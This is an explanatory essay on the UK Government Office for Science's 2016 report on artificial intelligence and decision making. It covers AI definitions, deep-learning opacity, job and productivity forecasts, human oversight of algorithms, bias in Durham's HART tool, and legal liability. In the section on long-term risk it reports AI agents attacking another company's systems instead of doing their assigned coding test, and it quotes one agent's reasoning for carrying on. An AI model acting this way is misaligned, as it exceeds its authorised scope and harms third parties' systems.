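# The UK Government Office for Science's 2016 report on artificial intelligence and decision making

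## What the report is and what it means by artificial intelligence

In November 2016 the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *Artificial intelligence: opportunities and implications for the future of decision making*. GO-Science brings scientific evidence to ministers and officials, and supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, then Sir Mark Walport. The twenty-page report discusses what machine learning could do for the economy and for government, and who should be accountable for the decisions it influences. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. The report concentrates on practical questions and keeps technical detail to a minimum.

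The report grew out of a seminar on law and ethics in February 2016 at the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Walport chaired the seminar with Mark Sedwill, the senior civil servant at the Home Office (the interior ministry), and both men signed the report's introduction. Later meetings included a closed workshop at the innovation charity Nesta, an evidence session for the Royal Society's review of machine learning, and talks with Microsoft Research and the Cambridge Computing Laboratory. GO-Science had set out to learn what legal and ethical problems government might face in using machine learning itself. The experts pressed it to consider the safe use of AI in wider society too, and the report covers both.

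The report is advice, though it is easy to mistake for government policy. An annex attributes its views to the Chief Scientific Adviser alone, and when Walport lists possible forms of regulation, he adds that none is currently suggested as government policy. However, Matt Hancock, then Minister for Digital and Culture, wrote a foreword that likens AI to steam power, and the trade site Tech Monitor wrote that the government was "driving the artificial intelligence agenda".

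Walport and Sedwill asked what AI is and how people are using it, how it is likely to affect productivity, and how best to manage the ethical and legal risks. They aimed to look three to five years ahead, to about 2021, for risks that officials could bring into an ongoing discussion of digital data.

On 12 October 2016, a month before the report's publication, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) criticised the government for having no strategy for the skills and investment that the field would need. It also found no sign of a leadership council that ministers had promised in March 2015. At the start of its inquiry, the committee had asked for a short statement of the evidence behind the government's AI policy, and the government could not produce one.

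Walport's report is probably not the missing statement, since the seminar took place a month before the committee opened its inquiry. One shared phrase suggests common drafting, however. The government had told the committee that it had "a role to play in managing and mitigating any risks that might arise". Walport's report uses the same thirteen words but attributes the opinion to "many experts".

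### From fixed rules to deep learning

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions that a computer can follow. In a rule-based program, a person writes the rules. The report's example is medical self-diagnosis, where fixed combinations of answers lead to fixed results. A patient who ticks fever, stiff neck and a dislike of bright light sees the same advice every time, and a programmer can find the line of code that produced it.

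Walport borrows a textbook definition of machine learning from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell: programs that "automatically improve with experience". He divides the field into supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers attached, and the program adjusts itself until its own answers match. A spam filter learns this way from messages that users have marked as junk. In unsupervised learning, the program looks for structure in examples that come without answers. It might group similar faces in a set of photographs to estimate how many people the set contains.

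This division does not easily accommodate reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts to the rewards they bring. The gap is noticeable even for 2016. DeepMind had used reinforcement learning in building AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, and Walport cites AlphaGo in his chapter on productivity.

Many learned programs give probabilistic outputs, which attach a likelihood to each answer. Suppose a spam filter gives each of 1,000 messages a 90% chance of being junk. If its estimates are accurate, about 100 of those messages are genuine. Somebody still has to decide whether a 90% chance is high enough to hide a message from its recipient.

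Deep learning, the most complex kind of system that the report describes, puts many layers of statistical operations between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives an example. In 2014, two researchers found that the early layers of an image-recognition network responded to edges and the deeper layers to increasingly complex patterns. The network had learned to detect edges during training, without anyone writing a rule for it.

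### Two accounts of artificial intelligence

The report explains the term "artificial intelligence" twice on the same page, and the explanations do not match. On the first account, AI goes beyond automating an existing process: it involves "setting an outcome and letting a computer program find its own way there", to a greater or lesser degree. Walport calls this a creative capacity and locates AI's power in it. On the second, which he introduces with the words "more generally", AI is the analysis of data to model some aspect of the world, together with the use of those models to predict what may happen. (The second is the one that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, later adopted.)

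For a spam filter the difference is harmless, since both accounts let it in. Other cases separate them.

| Case | Finds its own way to a set outcome | Models the world from data and predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter trained on marked messages | Yes | Yes |
| Straight line through ten years of hospital admissions, extended to next winter | Barely | Yes |
| Route planner searching a fixed road map for the shortest delivery round | Yes | No |
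| Medical questionnaire with fixed rules | No | No |
| High-frequency trading on pre-determined criteria | No | Only if data analysis produced the criteria |

The hospital forecast shows how broad the second account is. A line fitted to past admissions qualifies because it is an analysis of data that models part of the world and predicts a future event, as does most of the work statisticians did in the twentieth century. Any duty a regulator based on this definition would apply to an analyst with a spreadsheet. The first account might exclude the spreadsheet, but only if someone decides how much a program must work out for itself, and the phrase about greater or lesser degrees leaves that open.

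High-frequency trading is a harder case because it comes from the report's own box of AI uses. Walport describes algorithms that apply "pre-determined decision criteria" to market conditions faster than any human trader could. If people fixed the criteria beforehand, the program is not working out its own approach. It works like the medical questionnaire, which the report presents a few lines later as ordinary automation, in contrast to machine learning. A trading firm may well have derived its criteria from data. The second account would then cover the firm's research, but barely, if at all, the program that carries out the trades. The example's real similarity to the others in the box is its speed and scale.

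Walport explains in a note on terminology that the techniques came from several disciplines, which use the words differently, and that he prefers an umbrella term to an academic discussion. This is reasonable for an introduction aimed at officials, and the Commons committee also conceded that no single definition had won agreement. International bodies have since tried to be more exact. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the OECD has had a standard definition since 2019, and in 2023 it allowed that a system's objective may be "implicit". That change matters for Walport's first account, which assumes that somebody has set the outcome, because a system that has picked up its aims from training data may have no such person behind it.

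### Why deep learning resists explanation

The umbrella term does the most harm in the argument about opacity, which means that people cannot follow how a system got from its input to its output. Walport concedes that people can understand the simpler learning algorithms, including those with probabilistic outputs. He argues that deep learning differs because many layers of operations lie between input and output, and because an algorithm, not a person, defined them. He says its results are uncertain, like those of simpler methods, but the process behind them also "cannot be displayed in human-understandable terms". He concludes that machine learning is "fundamentally different" from the algorithms that automate routine office work.

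The premises concern only deep learning, but the conclusion covers all machine learning, including the algorithms he has just called understandable. A department that sorts applications with a short, readable decision tree should not claim that its system is opaque, but a hurried reader of this passage could accept that claim.

A large network is hard to read because it has so many numbers and they are entangled, with a single unit often playing a part in several unrelated patterns. The process isn't unreadable just because an algorithm chose those numbers. An algorithm also chooses the slope of the line through the hospital's admissions, and anyone can read a slope.

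The word "cannot" needs qualifying. Engineers can print every number in a network and every step of its arithmetic, but in 2016 they had no way to translate those steps into reasons. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records a more careful account, given to MPs that May by Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He said that people understood the underlying algorithms but not how the systems reached decisions, and that transparency comes in degrees, depending on who is looking and at what level of detail. On that view, opacity depends on the state of research and can be reduced.

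Walport's stronger wording reflected the common opinion of the time. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that for decades the conventional wisdom held models to be inscrutable "black boxes". Walport used the same phrase in a June 2017 GovInsider interview, *Britain's Science Chief on what we don't know about AI*, and said that nobody at DeepMind could explain exactly how AlphaGo had won. He concluded that because policymakers must be able to explain their decisions, AI is most useful to them as a source of advice.

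Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the internal workings of AI models can now be partly explained. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers traced some of the internal steps of its Claude models as graphs that people can read, though the method works poorly on long prompts and long chains of reasoning. Barez and colleagues report that many behaviours remain unexplained and that the most detailed methods can need more computing power than is practical for the largest models.

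### What a horizon of three to five years leaves out

The report does not discuss machines that match or exceed people across most tasks, or the possibility that people might lose control of them. It comes closest in its conclusion, where Walport mentions "remaining accountable for autonomous software agents" and asks for rules that can adapt to more advanced forms of AI. Business Insider's news story on the report, *UK chief scientist*, added warnings on these subjects from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

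Walport's office could easily have known of the concern. In April 2016 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price quoted Alan Turing's 1951 expectation that machines would at some stage "take control" in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, his written evidence to the Commons committee. Price asked for a standing body on the long-term future of AI under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, because he thought long-term issues would otherwise always lose out to short-term ones.

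At the hearing on 24 May, Cotton-Barratt told MPs that, across several surveys, the average expert gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human level in almost all domains by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of doing so in the 2020s. He also described the problem of ensuring that systems too powerful for people to monitor fully would still act in line with human interests.

Other witnesses thought general AI was remote. Nick Jennings, who had recently been a chief scientific adviser in government, told the same hearing that it was "an extremely long way away". If he was right, a note on the risks of the next three to five years could leave it out. No such system had appeared by 2021, so the omission did not make the report less accurate as a forecast.

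But Cotton-Barratt's argument did not depend on far more capable systems arriving soon. He argued that arrangements tend to persist once made, so legislators writing rules for the systems of 2016 should ask whether the same rules would work for far more capable ones. Considering only the near term excludes that question without assessing it. Walport seems to have seen merit in the general point, at least later. In the 2017 interview he said that people overpredict what technology will do in the short term and "underpredict what will happen in the long term".

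His first account of AI already contained the problem that a program that finds its own way to an outcome may find one nobody wanted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in July 2026, agents built by the AI company OpenAI attacked another company's systems instead of solving the coding test they had been given. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In an answer to Parliament on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the British government says that many experts take the loss of control over advanced AI seriously, and that its AI Security Institute has launched a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping such systems in line with human values.

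## Expected effects on the economy, jobs and the work of officials

Walport's chapter on productivity begins with how firms were already using AI in 2016. Ocado and Amazon used it to plan delivery routes and warehouse space, legal firms used it to search court records, and Google's email software used it to draft replies. He also expected new kinds of business, such as using fitness-tracker data to predict acute illness. He suggested that the biggest gain might come from machines "showing us new ways to think". As evidence, he cited a tweet by the head of DeepMind saying that Lee Sedol had won every game since his match with AlphaGo.

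### The economic forecasts and who made them

The Government Office for Science used other organisations' forecasts to quantify these hopes. One was that the world market for robots and AI systems would grow from $58bn in 2014 to $153bn in 2020. Walport credits "a 2015 US report", which Bank of America Merrill Lynch wrote when it was looking for places to invest. IZA World of Labor's *Looking for a hot investment?* (2015) lists aerospace, health care and mining among the bank's suggestions.

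Robots made up more than half of that market. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Merrill Lynch’s Top Picks in Robot and AI Stocks* (2017) quotes the bank's 2020 forecast as $83bn for robots and $70bn for AI-based analytics. Fortune (2015) puts the robot share at $32bn in 2014, which leaves about $26bn for AI. On these numbers, the bank expected AI sales to grow to 2.7 times their 2014 level by 2020, hardly faster than robot sales. Sales are also a poor guide to productivity because they don't measure how much customers gain from what they buy.

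Walport puts the cumulative benefits to Britain of big data and the internet of things (everyday objects that collect and exchange data) at £240bn between 2015 and 2020. The Centre for Economics and Business Research calculated the figure for SAS, a company that sells analytics software, and Walport's footnote names both. But £240bn was the estimate for big data alone. The Global Treasurer's *Big Data and the Internet of Things promise economic, jobs boost* (2016) gives £240.5bn for big data analytics and another £81.3bn for connected devices, and WiredGov's *Big Data and IoT worth £322 billion to the UK by 2020* (2016) confirms the first figure. Walport therefore understated the combined forecast by about a quarter.

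The researchers drew on 409 interviews with senior decision makers and on official data, and they expected efficiency gains to account for about £220bn of the £240bn. The sponsor's publicity, SAS's *UK companies to benefit by £322 billion from big data and IoT* (2016), more boldly calls the combined total twice the size of the education, health and defence budgets, but this compares six years of benefits with one year of spending. The forecast for 2020 alone was £62bn. Walport did describe the benefits as "cumulative".

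Walport's other evidence is weaker. He cites a "report from 2015" on savings for European governments, but the footnote cites a McKinsey study from 2011. A survey of 500 British businesses found that those making better use of customer data were 8% to 13% more productive, but this might only mean that well-run firms are good at both. Companies also told McKinsey that they expected "Industry 4.0", the combination of robotics, data and AI, to raise their productivity by 26%. Walport concludes that AI has "a central role in enabling all of this growth". But he concedes on the same page that it is hard to say where big data ends and machine learning begins, so nobody can work out how much of the growth AI would cause.

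An early test, Hainsworth's *Does Artificial Intelligence benefit UK businesses?* (2023), covers nearly the same years as the forecasts. It followed 457 UK firms from 2015 to 2019 and found that adopting AI had no statistically significant effect on turnover per employee. This is weaker evidence against Walport than it seems, because the official survey asked about AI only in 2019, and Hainsworth assumed that any firm using it then had used it in all five years. The method compares each firm with itself over time, so firms whose recorded AI use never changes add almost nothing to the estimate.

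National productivity looks better now than it did in 2016, partly because statisticians had been overestimating the hours that people worked. Some of the slow growth that AI was supposed to cure was therefore a measurement error. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, explains that the Office for National Statistics used to rely on a survey of workers and now combines it with other sources. This raised its estimate of average growth in output per hour between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) likewise reports that growth from 2007 to 2019 was twice what people had thought.

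Productivity growth has been stronger lately, with output per hour rising 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, used tax records to estimate that productivity rose 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 0.3% on the survey measure. But McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, put output per hour only 8.8% above its 2019 level, a rise of roughly 1.2% a year, which is about the same pace as in the decade before.

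It is unclear how much of the recent rise is due to AI. The Resolution Foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* finds that the recovery is spread across the economy and rejects the idea of an AI boom. This is evidence against the view that a few technology firms produced the whole recovery. It is weaker evidence against Walport's expectation that AI would help every sector, because a widely used technology might produce a broad recovery. The new ONS figures cannot yet settle the question because they cover only the economy as a whole.

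### Why one study found 35% and another 10%

Walport writes that Deloitte found 35% of UK jobs "will be affected by automation" within 10 to 20 years, while the OECD thought only 10% were at risk. But Deloitte had described the 35% as "at high risk". Walport's wording presents automation as more certain, but is less specific about its effect on those jobs.

Deloitte worked with Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers who in 2013 had estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) describe their method in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. Machine-learning researchers at an Oxford workshop read descriptions of occupations and judged whether computers could do them. Frey and Osborne kept the 70 judgments the experts were most confident in and fitted a model that linked them to nine attributes of the occupations,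 such as originality and manual dexterity. They then used the model to estimate the probability that computers could do each of the other 632 occupations, and called an occupation high-risk if the probability was above 70%.

Everyone in an occupation therefore gets the same score. For example, the ONS notes that junior consultants do more administration and less advising than senior ones, but Frey and Osborne rate them identically.

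Arntz and colleagues, whose study the OECD commissioned, scored individual workers instead, using a survey in which people reported what they did at work. They attached Frey and Osborne's scores to the American respondents and estimated how the score varied with a person's tasks, education and other characteristics. They then used that relationship to predict a score for each worker in 21 countries. Only 9% of American workers had a score of at least 70%, and the British share was 1.3 percentage points higher, which fits Walport's 10%.

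Their examples show why the number fell so far. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of those clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Shop assistants had a 92% chance, but only 4% do their jobs with neither.

The 70% threshold for high risk applies to a predicted score for the job as a whole, not to the share of its tasks that machines could do. PwC (2017) notes that both studies used the same cut-off. An invented economy of 100 jobs shows how much the estimates depend on it.

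| Workers | Jobs | Score by occupation | Score by own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks who process invoices alone | 10 | 72% | 90% |
| Clerks who also deal with clients | 25 | 72% | 65% |
| Everyone else | 65 | 20% | 20% |
| **Jobs at 70% or more** | | **35** | **10** |

One method classifies 35 jobs as high risk and the other classifies 10. But if the scores are real probabilities, the expected number of the 35 clerks' jobs that machines could do is about 25 under both methods (72% of 35, or 90% of 10 plus 65% of 25). With a cut-off of 60%, both would classify all 35 as high risk. The methods differ on which clerks are at risk, but in this example the difference between 35 and 10 comes entirely from the cut-off.

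Real scores are messier, but Arntz and colleagues found that scores moved away from both extremes when they looked at individuals, so the same cause probably explains part of the gap between the published figures. Their 10% relies on the same expert verdicts as the 35%, so it is not an independent estimate of what machines can do.

Walport adds that, according to the OECD, tasks could change considerably in a further 25% of jobs. The OECD's later *Going Digital* estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk and another 32% were likely to change significantly.

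### Whether automation must reduce employment

None of these percentages is a forecast of unemployment. Walport thinks automation may leave employment no lower, because new industries can grow as productivity raises incomes and cuts costs. Arntz and colleagues describe the mechanisms in more detail, and the full argument needs five premises:

1. Automating a task makes a product cheaper to produce.
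2. Somebody receives the saving, as lower prices, higher wages or profit.
3. People spend it on that product or on others, and firms spend money on the new machines.
4. Meeting this demand takes human work.
5. People who lose their jobs can move into the new ones reasonably soon.

If all five hold, total employment need not fall. Evidence from past technologies supports this argument well. Arntz and colleagues cite one study that found computerisation added a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010, and another that found industrial robots caused no fall in total working hours in 17 countries.

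Frey and Osborne object to the fifth premise. They argue that machines are now taking over tasks so quickly that retraining may no longer keep up, in which case jobs will disappear faster than people can fill new ones. Arntz and colleagues reply that firms adopt technology slowly, for reasons of cost, law and skill. In a 2015 German survey, only 18% of firms were familiar with Industry 4.0, and 4% had begun a project or were about to. The reply is persuasive for factory robots, which firms have to buy and install, but weaker for software that an office can start using the same day.

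The fourth premise is also less secure than it was. Frey and Osborne expected creativity and social intelligence to remain human strengths, and Walport followed them in advising workers to retrain for jobs that reward "empathy or creativity". Pérez-Ortiz (2024) points out in *From Prediction to Foresight* that language models could by then draft contracts and compose poetry. If machines can also do the new work, extra demand will not necessarily create jobs.

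Walport judged better when he warned that a degree "will not necessarily insulate an employee" whose work is routine. Arntz and colleagues had found the risk concentrated among people with little education and low incomes, and expected those workers to bear most of the burden of adjusting. That burden matters even if the total number of jobs stays stable, because a clerk who loses a job could still be unable to get one of the new ones.

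Walport treated the overall effect on jobs as uncertain, citing a Pew survey in which 48% of experts expected AI and robotics to destroy more jobs than they created and 52% expected the opposite. Deloitte's *Agiletown* (2014), the source of his 35% figure, predicted that new jobs in London would outnumber those lost.

The British figures for 2026 show no mass displacement so far. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report that output rose 2.0% in the year to the third quarter while hours worked fell 0.5%. Output per worker also rose 2.0%, so the number of workers must have stayed about the same, with each working slightly fewer hours on average. Some groups, such as new graduates, could still have lost jobs while others gained them. Deloitte's forecast covers a period of 10 to 20 years that runs to 2034, so it could still prove correct.

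Walport also repeated an official projection that the number of programmers and software developers would grow by about 20% between 2012 and 2022. That period ended just as ChatGPT appeared, so even an accurate projection would be little help in estimating the demand for programmers now that AI can write software.

### What departments hoped to gain

Walport listed four possible benefits of AI for government. Departments could anticipate demand for services such as health and social care, and send resources where they would do most good. Officials could find relevant information faster and reduce fraud and error. Digital records and visualisations could make decisions more transparent. Departments could also better understand the groups they serve, and so offer everyone the right support.

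The promise of transparency is hard to reconcile with his account of deep learning. A digital record can show which system an official consulted, what it recommended and what the official did next. If the system is opaque, the record will not show the reasons for its recommendation. Transparency is more plausible for simple systems and for the human part of a decision.

He was right that officials would use AI to prepare advice. Pérez-Ortiz reports that a government tool called Redbox has streamlined work in ministers' offices, and cites a 2024 Cabinet Office report in which 37% of departments were actively using AI, 25% were piloting it and 11% were planning to. These figures don't measure whether AI saved money or improved decisions.

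### The official who checks the machine

For decisions too important to automate, Walport promised that there would "always be a 'human in the loop'", a person who must approve or can change the machine's recommendation. He recognised that this person's position is difficult. If officials never question the machine, they provide no oversight and the decision is effectively automatic. If they do question it, they may look reckless, especially if things turn out badly. Agreeing is safer for an official's career, because an official who follows bad advice can blame the machine, while one who rejects good advice has no such excuse.

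Officials may also get more accurate results by agreeing with the system. Suppose it makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. An official overrides 100 of them, 40 correctly. Those 40 overrides reduce the system's 50 errors to 10, but the other 60 turn right answers into wrong ones, which brings the total to 70. The official made the results worse despite finding four-fifths of the system's errors, eight times as many as random overrides would be expected to find.

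If a system makes *E* errors and an official overrides it *n* times, *c* of them correctly, *E* + *n* − 2*c* errors remain. Overriding therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Since *c* cannot exceed *E*, *n* must also be less than 2*E*, a limit that falls as the system makes fewer errors. If the system makes 50 errors, an official who overrides 100 decisions or more cannot reduce that number, however good their judgement, but 60 overrides, 36 of them right, would reduce it to 38.

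The sum treats all errors as equally harmful, which few public services would. For example, the 40 good overrides might each prevent a wrongful refusal of benefits, while the 60 bad ones each pay someone who does not qualify. The official would then have done more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than one and a half times as harmful as a wrongful payment.

The example also assumes that everyone can find out the right answer afterwards. *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (Oswald, 2018) gives reasons to doubt this. Courts and police can see whether the people they release commit crimes, but not what the people they detained would have done. The official may also have to decide something different from what the machine forecasts. A custody officer in England must decide whether there are reasonable grounds for believing that detention is necessary, and a forecast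 of reoffending is only one part of that. In such cases an official can reject the machine's conclusion without disputing its forecast.

Oswald takes seriously the opposing view of the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl, who held that people should use a formula where it predicts better than a committee, and improve it if it lacks a fact the committee has. She answers that public systems will always lack some facts, for legal and technical reasons. A Durham police tool, for instance, used only the force's own records. Some people will always have relevant circumstances that the system was not trained to handle, and officials must be free to consider them.

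English administrative law offers a way out of Walport's dilemma, because it also makes it risky to agree blindly with an algorithm. A public body with discretion must consider each decision individually. It can have a general policy, but it cannot refuse to listen to someone who asks for an exception, and a minister who approves other people's advice without considering it acts unlawfully. Oswald reasons that a body whose staff rely unthinkingly on an algorithm could break the same rules, either by restricting its own discretion or by handing its decision to an outside supplier. She adds that evidence of "meaningful" human involvement is vital for showing that a decision was not automated under EU data protection law.

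Officials must consider whether each case has features the system missed, but they can reasonably conclude that most cases do not. An official who examines all 1,000 cases and changes the decision in ten for solid reasons meets the legal duty without overriding good advice.

Officials who disagree with the system have two further protections. They can record how they weighed the relevant factors, and whether and why they departed from the recommendation. Their superiors can then judge the decision by what was reasonable at the time. Oswald quotes police guidance that a decision maker who acted reasonably "should not be blamed for a poor outcome". For example, if the system rates a woman a medium risk but an officer releases her because she has strong family ties and a plan to treat her addiction, a later offence does not by itself make the decision wrong.

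Records can turn into stock phrases, and reviewers find it hard to set hindsight aside after something terrible has happened. The courts have also avoided imposing a general duty to give reasons, though they are more willing to expect reasons where liberty is at stake. Departments could check a sample of overrides to learn which kinds turn out to be right. Without such checks, no official can know whether their overrides are right more than half the time. Oswald predicted that if public bodies treated an algorithm's prediction as binding, someone would challenge them in court for ignoring the merits of the case.

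## Bias, responsibility and transparency

The report's chapter on risks begins with statistical profiling, which uses past data about groups to predict a person's traits or behaviour. Insurers use it to assess risk, merchants to target customers and police to assess threats. Walport warned that profiling can unjustly stereotype people by ethnicity, lifestyle or home area. He also warned that it will always get some people wrong, just as medical tests always produce some false positives (healthy people flagged as ill) and false negatives (missed cases).

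### Most of the people a good system flags may be innocent

A system that looks for something rare can make a surprisingly large number of mistakes. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| Claims | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
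| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| **All** | **5,850** | **94,150** | **100,000** |

Only about 15% of the flagged claims are fraudulent. Catching every fraud would raise that share only to 17%. For half the flags to be correct, the office would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of honest claims to about 0.9%. In general, if a share *p* of claims is fraudulent, and the system flags a share *s* of the frauds and *f* of the honest claims, the fraudulent share of the flagged claims is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

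Whether 15% is good enough depends on what officials do with the flagged claims. If they checked 5,850 claims at random, they would expect to find about 58 frauds, so the system makes their checks about 15 times as productive. But if they stop paying everyone it flags, 4,950 honest people lose their income. Walport writes that the principle of "innocent until proven guilty" guides the use of such predictions in Britain. In this example, the principle matters most when an official decides whether to investigate or punish someone the system has flagged.

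The average can also hide large differences between groups. A 5% false-alarm rate could mean 4% for nine-tenths of honest claimants and 14% for the rest. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018) quotes the Information Commissioner on risk scores in some US states, which wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

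### Bias without a biased rule

Walport's example of bias is a university that trains an algorithm on its past admissions. If its tutors used to demand higher marks from applicants from certain schools, an algorithm trained to reproduce their choices will learn to do the same. If the university then tests the algorithm by comparing its choices with the tutors', reproducing their prejudice will count as accuracy. Nobody discovers how the rejected applicants would have done, and once the algorithm's own choices enter the records, retraining reinforces the pattern.

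Walport advises technologists to identify biases in their data and assess their effects. They also need to examine what they have asked the program to predict. The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) describes a US healthcare algorithm that used patients' past spending to measure their medical needs. Black and white patients who had spent the same amount did not necessarily have the same needs, so the algorithm identified proportionately fewer of the very sick black patients. People could find and correct the fault because they knew which measures the algorithm used.

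Walport reassures readers that public bodies in the UK tend not to use race, nationality or address as criteria. But other data can act as proxies for these criteria. Louise Amoore, a professor at Durham University, told the Commons committee that US algorithms for predicting the outcome of criminal trials had learned proxies for race, such as postcodes, even after their developers removed race from the data. If one ethnic group makes up 80% of a district and 10% of the surrounding city, a lower score for everyone in the district will mostly hurt that group. Leaving out ethnicity also makes such bias harder to detect, because an office that doesn't record ethnicity cannot compare error rates between groups.

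Durham's police used addresses in their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted people they had arrested into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Those at moderate risk could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution. The tool's developers trained it on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, using 34 predictors (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018, *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*). The campaign group Big Brother Watch points out in *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* that the predictors included two kinds of postcode, and quotes a draft of Oswald and colleagues' paper on the risk of "a kind of feedback loop". If police patrol a district heavily, they make more arrests there. The tool then rates the district's residents as riskier, which seems to justify more patrols.

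After a review, Durham Constabulary removed a postcode field. According to Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing*, this removed only some of the postcode information. Most of the other predictors concerned a person's criminal history, which also depends partly on where police patrol, so deleting every postcode would have weakened the feedback loop between patrols and predictions but might not have ended it.

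According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled*, Durham police used HART on more than 12,000 people between 2016 and 2021. A British force was therefore using addresses to assess individuals in the year Walport published his reassurance. One force does not disprove a claim about what public bodies "tend" to do. But Walport also reassured readers that police more often use predictions to choose districts than to target individuals, in which case they are acting on location itself. He recognised the danger two pages later, noting that police officers' behaviour affects the arrest figures used to train such systems.

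HART's defenders can reply that people are biased and inaccurate too. Durham's police told MPs not to judge algorithms against "some hypothetical perfection". In a test on just under 15,000 custody events from 2013, HART was right 62.8% of the time, though it identified only 52.7% of those who turned out to be high-risk. In *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, Thompson (2022) reports preliminary research that found HART slightly more accurate overall than custody sergeants. This comparison is fair, and a force that scrapped the tool might make more mistakes, but it doesn't show whether HART's mistakes fell disproportionately on people from poor districts.

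### Consent to facts that nobody disclosed

AI can also infer private facts from public data, including the online behaviour of a person's friends, relatives and colleagues. Walport notes that these inferences may go beyond what the person agreed to reveal. For example, a man might let a shop record his purchases, and a program might then estimate from them, perhaps wrongly, that he has diabetes, without anyone having asked him. Consent ordinarily protects people by letting them withhold facts, so it protects them much less when an organisation can infer those facts, perhaps from data that other people supplied.

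The Commons committee's account of Cambridge Analytica, a political data company, shows that an app can use one person's consent to collect many other people's data. About 270,000 Facebook users reportedly agreed to let a personality quiz use their data. The app also took data from their friends and contacts, at least 87 million people in all, or roughly 320 for every person who agreed. The Law Commission says an organisation may be unable to obtain informed consent even from the people it asks if it cannot explain how an opaque system will use their data.

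Walport refers organisations to the Information Commissioner's code on anonymisation and advises them to review their protections as AI improves. This advice helps guard against re-identification, in which someone works out whom an anonymous record describes, but it does little for a customer whose name the shop already knows.

### Who pays when nobody was careless

When AI causes harm, people will want compensation, and Walport thought the law on this was "largely untested". In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Courts judge professionals by what a reasonable member of their profession would have done. Walport doubted that algorithms should be compared with professionals in this way. An algorithm modelled on existing practice might meet the standard by default, as the university's program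 would if reasonable tutors shared the old prejudice. The Law Commission also doubts the comparison, because a system may be better than a person at some parts of a task and worse at others.

English law avoids part of this problem because an AI system is not a legal person, so courts must ask whether the people who built or used it were careless. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published a statement on how existing law applies to AI. It concluded that the law can largely cope without special rules, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that doctors are still judged, broadly, by whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what they did. But the standard could change as professions adopt AI. The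 Law Gazette reports the taskforce's view that a lawyer might be liable for not using AI if a reasonably careful colleague would have used it.

Walport expected a body of case law to develop as courts gained experience. Nearly ten years later, the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos introduced the taskforce's statement by saying that "few cases have reached the courts". One possible reason, which Walport had identified, is that people may not be able to tell that anything went wrong. An applicant whom the university's algorithm rejects unfairly gets the same letter as any other rejected applicant, and the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of applications. Even victims who suspect a fault may need expensive experts, and developers may withhold the evidence as a trade secret.

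Some harms may leave nobody liable. The Law Commission imagines a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. Its makers had followed every standard, and it had never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. Arguing that they took all reasonable precautions would be a better defence than arguing that the injury was unforeseeable, because the law counts even small risks as foreseeable and a robot moving around a home might obviously hurt a child. If a court agrees that they took such precautions, the family cannot recover damages in negligence. The Commission adds that such gaps also exist outside AI and are not always unjust, since many accidents are nobody's fault.

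Because responsibility for an algorithm's decisions can be uncertain, Walport proposed making a chief executive or other senior person accountable for them. He thought the public would be unlikely to trust AI without a measure like this. The measure might also encourage organisations to take out new kinds of liability insurance, or lead to insurance becoming a condition of using AI in sensitive areas.

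However, this person may not understand the system or control how it behaves. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard that developers may not know how others will use their tool, and that users may not know how it works. Pavel Klimov, of the Law Society's technology group, warned that strict liability (liability without fault) could make innocent users pay for losses they would not normally be liable for.

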